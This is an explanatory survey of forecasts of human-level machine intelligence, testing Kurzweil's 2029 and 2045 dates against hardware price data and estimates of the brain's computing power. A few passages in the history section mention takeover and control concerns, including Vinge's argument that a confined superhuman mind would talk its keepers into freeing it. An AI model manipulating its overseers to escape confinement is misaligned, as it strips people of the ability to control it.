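# Timelines and trajectories of machine intelligence: the optimistic and the risk-focused positions

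## The claims and the people who make them

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, forecasts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that a "singularity", a period of change so fast that it transforms human life, will come around 2045. He is the best known of several writers who think they can date the arrival of machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. He first named 2029 in 1999, when many experts thought it too bold, according to La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* notes that he kept both dates in his 2024 book.

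In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) calculations per second, and predicted that a computer that fast would cost about $1,000 by 2020. He expected brain scanning to improve quickly enough to give scientists working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then apply the brain's principles to the cheap computers and build human-level machines by the end of the 2020s. Those machines could improve their own designs in shorter and shorter cycles, until unaided people could no longer keep up.

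The forecast rests on five claims in a row:

1. Hardware: the computing that a dollar buys grows at a predictable rate.
2. Capacity: the brain does a finite amount of computing that scientists can estimate, so the hardware has a known target.
3. Software: brain science will show how intelligence works in time to make use of the hardware.
4. Acceleration: machines go on improving past the human level, and faster than before, because they can work on their own design.
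5. Outcome: the result is good for people.

The 2029 date depends on the claims about hardware, capacity and software, and the 2045 date depends on those plus the claim about acceleration. Whether anyone should look forward to either date depends only on the claim about outcome. The software claim is unusual because the 2029 date could still be right if it were false, since somebody might build machine intelligence by a method that owes little to neuroscience.

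### The basic concepts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. The speed of exponential growth is usually measured by its doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* years is 2<sup>*t/d*</sup> times as large after *t* years. Kurzweil puts the doubling time for information technology at about one year, which gives a factor of about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty.

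Small differences in doubling time have large effects over decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked from a slower rate than Kurzweil's annual doubling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to a cent in 1970. That is a doubling time of about 18 months, which yields a millionfold improvement over thirty years, a thousand times less than annual doubling does.

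Exponential growth is also easy to overlook in its early stages. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and by the last square he has 18 million trillion.

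A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals, and a synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. A human brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It is about 2.5 millimetres thick and, in humans, the size of a large dinner napkin when flattened. Much of the brain's processing for vision, language and reasoning happens there.

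A neural network is a computer program loosely based on this arrangement. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and it learns from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. The learning methods date from the 1980s, when computers could simulate only a few hundred units with a single layer between input and output (Sejnowski, 2015, *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*). Present-day chatbots are far larger neural networks.

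Training such a network takes far more computing than running it each time. In training, a computer adjusts the network's connections over a vast number of examples, whereas running the finished network means using it to answer a question or carry out a task. The speed of the brain is at best a guide to the computing needed to run a human-level machine, so a forecaster still needs a separate estimate for training one.

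"Human-level AI" is the least settled term of all, and forecast dates differ partly because people are forecasting different things. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum's editors asked technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain, and got answers to what were in effect different questions. The psychologist Gary Marcus took it to mean reading, understanding and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people do, and said 20 to 50 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to ask about machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and said well over a hundred. Ruchir Puri of IBM wanted to include empathy and caring. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) included a body in the standard, since its goal is a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities.

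One attempt at a fixed standard is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot. Kurzweil uses the test as the marker for his 2029 prediction. An advantage of the test is that it requires no theory of intelligence, but the result depends on how long the conversation lasts and how rigorously the judge questions them, and critics can object that imitation is different from understanding.

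Surveys of forecasters usually report a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. A single forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2040 can still think there is a serious chance that it happens by 2030 and a serious chance that it never happens.

### A short history

People have worried about machine intelligence for about as long as they have predicted it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control.

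The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good also thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, which is an early version of the software claim. He held that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also called it the last invention people would need to make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

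Moravec based his forecasts on hardware. His adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec, who was trying to get a computer to see in stereo, concluded that the machines were far too slow. He began estimating how much computing the brain does and when that much would become affordable. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to equal humans within forty years, by about 2028. Eleven years later he predicted 2040, a delay of about as many years as had passed. But the later forecast was for a complete robot, and he still expected a $1,000 machine to have the computing power by about 2030.

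Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did the most to attach the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) relied largely on the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave a range of years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the previous thirty. Good, for example, had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vinge criticized Good for describing the runaway process without following up its "most disturbing consequences", rather than for this forecast.

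Kurzweil generalised the hardware trend. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), his 2001 essay and his 2005 book, he argued that technologies contribute to their own improvement, so progress is exponential and the exponent itself grows. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and bases his predicted dates on it.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, focuses more on the brain's design than on the price of chips. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he described the brain as a memory system that uses past sequences of events to make predictions, according to WILL's *Jeff Hawkins*, and in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he extended this into a theory of the neocortex. He believes truly intelligent machines will have to copy some of the brain's principles. In *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, an interview with Sima, he dismissed chatbots as having learned only the statistics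 of text. He also saw no direct existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the opposite view of the dangers to many readers with *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that his main concern was "scalable control", the problem of building an AI that keeps behaving as its makers intend however intelligent it becomes.

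### Who accepts which claim

Almost everyone in this history accepts that computing grows fast and somewhat predictably. There is more disagreement about how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case those computers might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge admitted that if this second minority was right, the singularity might never come.

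People who otherwise agree about machine intelligence disagree about how fast software will advance. Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that the controversy had moved from hardware to algorithms, and he pointed to progress in brain scanning in response. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he expected machine intelligence only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. Bostrom also considered progress in algorithms harder to predict than progress in hardware, though he found human-level AI "within a small number of decades" credible. People who doubt early dates have usually focused on software. Marcus, for example, thought in 2017 that the techniques of the time were too weak for the hard problems in language and common sense. In 2026 the economist John Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and in *The Singularity has been postponed*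 (Quiggin, 2026) he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years off.

Optimists and risk-focused writers often agree about acceleration. An optimist here is someone who expects advanced AI to turn out well, whatever date they give. A risk-focused writer gives substantial probability to catastrophe and reasons from there. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion, as Kurzweil does. Their institute exists to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from it. Hawkins, an optimist, rejects the intelligence explosion because he thinks self-improving machines would soon run into limits on how large and fast computers can be.

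The camps' real disagreement is about the outcome. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so the resulting civilisation will still be human. Vinge and Bostrom see no guarantee that it will.

### When it comes and whether it goes well

When AI will arrive and whether to welcome it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Around 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarmed article in *Wired*, arguing that humanity should give up certain dangerous technologies, and event organisers began pairing him with Kurzweil as pessimist and optimist. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy's remedy, but he reports that he usually ended up defending Joy on feasibility. On one panel, a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears because self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil sided with Joy on the timing. He replied that a hundred years was about right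 *at today's rate of progress*, but that the rate doubles every decade, so the same work would take only 25 years. (Doubling every decade gives nearer 30 by itself, but Kurzweil also has the acceleration speeding up.)

Since the two questions are separate, there are four possible combinations, and each has at least one plausible representative.

Kurzweil is the obvious example of someone who expects machine intelligence to arrive soon and turn out well. He also acknowledges the dangers. He wrote in 2005 that engineered viruses already posed an existential threat, and in 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that every technology since fire had carried both promise and peril. He proposes that humans merge with AI and put more effort into defensive technology.

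Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030 at the latest, a year after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and thought it dangerous. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He also doubted that people could keep such a machine confined. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would set it free. He did not think laws could stop people from building one, because the competitive advantage was too great.

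Brooks comes closest to the view that machine intelligence will arrive late and turn out well. He expected it to take well over a century and had no qualms about it, but his reason was that nobody can say anything sensible about a world so distant, so he was declining to worry rather than predicting a good outcome. Martine Rothblatt, an advocate of transhumanism (the use of technology to surpass human biological limits), did argue for a good outcome, telling *IEEE Spectrum* that there is no market for a bad robot and so human customers will select for friendly ones. But she placed the arrival of machine intelligence only somewhere in the 21st century, which could be early or late.

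The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to the view that machine intelligence will arrive late and be dangerous. He expected human-level computers within a century if engineers manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they do not. He compared the change to the shift from foraging to farming, and said that anyone without qualms about it wasn't paying attention. The danger he predicted is milder than Vinge's. He expected computers to displace people from almost all jobs, but he also expected humans to own most of the capital and grow rich very quickly.

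## Extrapolating the price of computing

Kurzweil supports his hardware claim with a mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The model describes how two quantities change over time *t*. *V* is the computing power a fixed sum of money buys, in calculations per second. *W* is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers.

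### The equations

Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, since better computers help engineers to design the next ones:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*W*

*dW/dt* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*V*

Here *dW/dt* is the rate at which knowledge grows, and each *c* is a constant. Putting *c*<sub>1</sub>*W* in place of *V* gives *dW/dt* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*W*. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

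*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*t*</sup>

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the knowledge at the start, and *V* rises in step. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, and it doesn't match Kurzweil's data. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and the doubling time shrank from three years early in the century to two in the middle and one at the end.

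To get the extra acceleration he brings in money. Spending on computing, *N*, has also grown exponentially, so he writes *N* = *c*<sub>3</sub>e<sup>*c*<sub>4</sub>*t*</sup> and supposes that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power per dollar:

*dW/dt* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*NV* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>3</sub>e<sup>*c*<sub>4</sub>*t*</sup>*W*

The percentage growth rate of *W* now rises exponentially too. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential inside the exponent of another:

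*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> exp[(*c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>3</sub>/*c*<sub>4</sub>) e<sup>*c*<sub>4</sub>*t*</sup>]

Kurzweil also considers a case of faster growth, in which knowledge *W* grows at the rate *dW/dt* = *W<sup>a</sup>*, with *a* greater than 1. If *a* = 2 and *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 2 at *t* = 1/2, 4 at *t* = 3/4 and 8 at *t* = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before *t* = 1, when *W* becomes infinite. For any *a* above 1, *W* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*a* − 1) from the same starting point.

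He rejects this version because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy, and because his data fit a double exponential. The growth rate in his model becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, so his "singularity" is not a mathematical one.

Some of Kurzweil's critics have attacked the version he rejects. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess takes up Kurzweil's remark that the next twentieth century's worth of progress would take about 14 years, and the one after that seven. Bess continues the halving until, about 27 years on, a century of change happens in eight hours. His criticism of the remark is fair, since repeated halving is exactly the *a* = 2 pattern, but the double exponential speeds up much more gently.

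A more serious weakness is that the model produces exponential growth only if the exponent *a* is exactly 1. If *a* is slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date, and if it is slightly below 1, growth falls behind any exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil defends simple proportionality as conservative, arguing that innovations multiply one another's effects. But that argues for faster growth than proportionality gives, and in his own appendix it leads to the infinite result. It also leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find as engineers use up the easy ones. Nobody has a measure of *W* apart from the computers it is supposed to explain, so the equations can't settle the matter, and the evidence for them is the curve itself.

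### One technology after another

People often object that exponential growth always ends. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food. Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles many times in a tiny fraction of a second and then either uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes any single technology as following an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. Moore's law is the best-known case. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors that fit on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, which he put at every two years from the mid-1970s. Kurzweil expected this to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

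He claims that computing as a whole does not level off, because a new technology takes over when the old one does. He counts five so far: the electromechanical punched-card machines of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. For the sixth he proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, and he listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as further candidates. In his view, technology draws on its own growing stock of methods, which has no limit this century comparable to the supply of grass that limits a rabbit population.

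The argument gives a reason not to equate the end of Moore's law with the end of progress. It does not show that a successor will be ready on time or improve faster than its predecessor, and the double exponential requires both at every handover. The argument also rests on only four handovers. The most recent change of leader is less radical than the one Kurzweil described. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an update of his chart, shows the lead passing from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs) and then to chips designed for neural networks. These are all integrated circuits, so the fifth technology has become more specialised and the sixth has yet to take over.

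### The formula and the hardware

Kurzweil fitted his curve to the twentieth-century machines and got this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10<sup>6.00 × (20.40/6.00)<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11</sup>

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little more than a day. For 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The formula implies a doubling time that falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

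For 2023, the exponent of 10 is 6 × (20.40/6.00)<sup>1.23</sup> − 11 = 16.03, so $1,000 should have bought about 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. That is Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, which he bases on the computing needed to simulate the functions of its regions. For 2026, the same calculation gives 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>, or ten brains.

Any comparison with real chips depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which is the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster. VentureBeat's *MIPS to exaflops in just 40 years* points out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, quotes speeds for 4-bit and 8-bit operations, whereas supercomputer ratings use 64-bit ones. The comparison below uses 8 bits, which is generous to Kurzweil but in the spirit of his forecast. He assumed that from 2000 onwards most computing would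 be neural-network arithmetic at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional kind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter. It measures performance in operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, and adjusts prices for inflation. The figure rose from 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> at the end of 2025, an average of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Dividing by 8 and multiplying by 1,000 converts the figure to Kurzweil's terms.

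| Year | Kurzweil's formula, per $1,000 | AI chips sold, 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 | Formula divided by hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> (first quarter) | about 150 |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> (last quarter) | about 290 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> (October, if Epoch's trend continued) | about 460 |

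Hardware in late 2026 is roughly at the level the formula predicted for 2018. On Epoch's trend, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> 8-bit operations per second in about 2036.

An average over all sales may be too harsh a test, since most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. Google's TPU v6e chip does better, at about 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> per $1,000, but that counts only what Google pays to have the chip made, and it is still about 110 times less than the formula gives for 2025. Consumer graphics cards are also cheap for their speed. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an online post defending Kurzweil's curve, credits Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 card with 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per $1,000, or 26 times less than the formula gives for 2023. All of these figures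 use peak speeds from specification sheets, which chips seldom reach in real work.

Kurzweil's own updated figures support much the same conclusion. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he credits a recent Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000. That is a twentieth of what his formula gives for 2023. He also says the points on his chart, which now starts in 1939, lie in a straight line. Each step up the chart's axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount, so a straight line means exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He quotes a 75 quadrillion-fold rise, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

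The formula did well for a while after he published it. Steven Ponce's chart of Epoch's GPU data at 32-bit precision shows the best card of 2008 delivering about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second per $1,000, slightly more than the formula's 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>. By 2022 the best card delivered 100 times as much per dollar, but the formula's prediction had risen by a factor of 16,000. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cautions that 32-bit figures understate what newer chips do in AI work, which uses lower precision. The figures also leave out electricity and cooling. Switching to 8-bit precision makes up part of the shortfall from the formula, but the table shows that a large gap remains.

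Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers came much closer. In 2001 he wrote that they would match one brain by 2010, which he then estimated at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed on a 64-bit algebra problem. Its leader in November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Japan's K computer passed 10<sup>16</sup>, another of his brain estimates, a year later, and China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> in June 2013. His forecast was therefore one to three years early, depending on the estimate used. But the list doesn't account for price, and a government can get a faster machine by paying for a bigger one.

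### How regular the trend has been

The recent shortfall is easy to miss on a chart of the whole period since 1900. The 2023 post adds a graphics card, the $270 AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's plot and describes the trend as continuing "essentially unabated". The card delivers about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second per $1,000, less than a hundredth of what the formula gives for that year. But the vertical axis covers more than twenty factors of ten, so a hundredfold error, or two factors of ten, takes up only about a tenth of the height.

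The trend also depends on which machines are plotted. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk at Stanford, the speaker explains that the dots on the chart are the price-performance leaders of their day. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* mentions thousands of "invisible dots" below them, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. Plotting only the leaders is a reasonable way to show what the best technology can do, but when general-purpose processors improve more slowly, the chart switches to a more specialised chip, whose operations are less useful for other work.

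The curve is less smooth when more machines are included. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collects price and performance data on 253 devices, going back to arithmetic by hand. Nordhaus found little improvement before the Second World War and a sharp break in the trend around 1944. The cost of computing then fell at about 45% a year for a decade. The rate of decline was 22% in the decade after 1975, 74% after 1985 and 61% after 1995. (These are continuously compounded rates; 69% would halve the cost every year.) Progress was very fast for sixty years, but it did not steadily accelerate. In this data, the long, gentle start of Kurzweil's curve looks more like stagnation followed by sudden improvement, which also weakens the case for a regular succession of five technologies.

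Growth in computing per dollar slowed again in the 2010s. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), from AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about AI forecasts, compares four long-run datasets and finds that computing per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century. At the rate for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, tenfold growth would have taken 10 to 16 years. That is a doubling every three to five years, when Kurzweil's formula gave a doubling every year.

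The 2023 post answers figures like these by arguing that a short window captures only one technology as it flattens out, and that anyone who had extrapolated a plain exponential at any point in the previous hundred years would have guessed too low. But one could dismiss any slowdown this way, however long, as the tail of one more S-curve. The post does make a testable forecast of about a thousandfold improvement by 2030 on the accelerating curve, against tenfold on a plain exponential. A steady climb towards a thousandfold would have meant a gain of about 15 times between early 2023 and the end of 2025, whereas Epoch's average rose 2.5 times.

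Kurzweil was right that growth had sped up over the long run. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, using only record-setting machines, and rejected a plain exponential for all six. They then fitted three faster curves: one that reaches infinity on a definite date, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two plain exponentials joined at a break. All three fitted the past about equally well. The double exponential came third on a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, but the gap was too small to rule it out.

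Past the end of the data, however, the three curves "diverge wildly". If the history is two exponentials with a break between them, the acceleration has already happened and there is no reason to expect more. Only the double exponential gives Kurzweil's dates. Twentieth-century data could not distinguish it from the other two curves, and evidence since then has counted against it.

Physical limits are a reason to expect a slowdown. Engineers can't make transistors smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the chip. The 2023 post's author replies that the measure is computing *per dollar*, so prices can keep falling even if chips stop improving. Another commenter adds that Nvidia reportedly keeps 80 to 90% of the sale price of its top chips, so competition might cut the cost of computing tenfold, though only once. Competition wouldn't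 help with the AMD card that the post relies on, because AMD made an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023.

Nagy and colleagues cite the investor Steve Jurvetson's observation that the price of a chip factory doubles every three years. At that rate, the price rises tenfold in a decade, and chipmakers can pay it only by selling far more chips.

### The calculation behind 2045

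Kurzweil gets the date of the singularity from the same hardware trend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from his book, roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second.
2. By then the world spends $10<sup>12</sup> a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers therefore add at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains at 10<sup>16</sup> each.
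4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>26</sup>, so each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. A change that large is the singularity.

AI Impacts points out that this calculation counts the computers made in a year, when it should compare living brains with the computers in use. The difference is probably small if machines last only a few years. A bigger problem is the factor of a billion. Kurzweil says the early 2030s won't qualify because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough, but he doesn't explain why matching the whole human race every year falls short or why a billion times as much is the right amount. With a threshold of a thousand or a million, the same reasoning would give an earlier date. The argument also counts machines' accuracy and ability to run at full capacity in their favour without showing that they would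 be better than brains overall, and it leaves out the software claim.

The figures don't quite agree with his formula either. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings, or one about every five months. The formula never gets near that pace in those years. It gives 10<sup>17</sup> in 2026 and 10<sup>26</sup> in 2049. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil puts the later milestone at 2055, give or take a year or two.

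Spending has supported Kurzweil's forecast better than any other part of his calculation. Epoch's sales data put purchases of AI chips at about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, a fivefold rise in two years, while performance per dollar a little more than doubled. The chips sold in 2025 can together perform about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> 8-bit operations per second, equal to three million brains on Kurzweil's estimate. Reaching ten billion brains a year by 2032 would take about 3,200 times as much. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, it will be 16 times higher by then, and spending would have to rise 200-fold, to nearly $40 trillion a year. With the $1 trillion a year that Kurzweil assumed, the same trend reaches ten billion brains a year in about 2042, and a billion times that in the 2090s. Three years of chip sales are a very weak basis for a forecast for the 2090s,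 but the half-century gap between that date and 2045 shows how heavily Kurzweil's date depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

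## Estimating the computing power of the brain

Forecasters can use the falling price of computing to predict when machine intelligence will arrive only if they know how much computing power it requires. Kurzweil's targets of 10<sup>16</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second are two of many published estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup>. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about which of the brain's activities a computer would have to copy.

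Recent work measures computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Kurzweil's calculations and Moravec's computer instructions are only roughly equivalent to FLOPs, but the estimates differ so much that the difference in units hardly matters.

### Adding up the connections

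Kurzweil reached his 2001 figure with one multiplication:

10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate assumes that every connection constantly performs 200 calculations per second. In the standard picture of the brain, a synapse computes when an electrical pulse, or spike, arrives from another neuron, and most neurons fire rarely. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, puts the average at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Using that rate instead of 200, Kurzweil's multiplication gives only 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second.

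Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals between cells. He assumes the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, which together receive 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike a synapse receives. One FLOP is enough for a simple model of the spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and the rest is a margin for complications. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to model whether it fires. The total comes to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

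He thinks learning probably fits within the same range. The brain has other signals too, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, but he expects them to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

The total could still be much too low. In 2005 Kurzweil also gave a figure of 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, this figure is based on each connection handling 100 signals a second and each signal taking 1,000 calculations. Carlsmith mentions a neural network, trained to imitate a single neuron, that could imply 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for a whole brain. The total could also be too high. Many neurons may duplicate one another's work, and applying the same method of counting parts to an ordinary computer would overstate its speed.

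Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists about ten earlier estimates that multiply the number of synapses by firing rates. They range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> and differ mainly in their inputs. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because a flaw in the shared method would affect them all.

### Scaling up from one part

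Another approach is to work out how much computing it takes to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up to the whole. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treats its job as detecting edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

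The scaling factor is a weak point. Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled up by neuron count and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Those counts would give a factor of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10<sup>12</sup>. Carlsmith finds factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

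Moravec's starting figure for the retina is doubtful too, because the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling those numbers up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. However, Carlsmith suspects that the networks use far more computing power than the retina's job requires.

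Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain ran at 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second, the fraction would be about one in 3,000, which sounds just as plausible because the brain didn't evolve to play chess.

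Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to keep pace. For his middle estimate, he assumes that matching people fully would take 100 times as much computation and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and varying them widens the range to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

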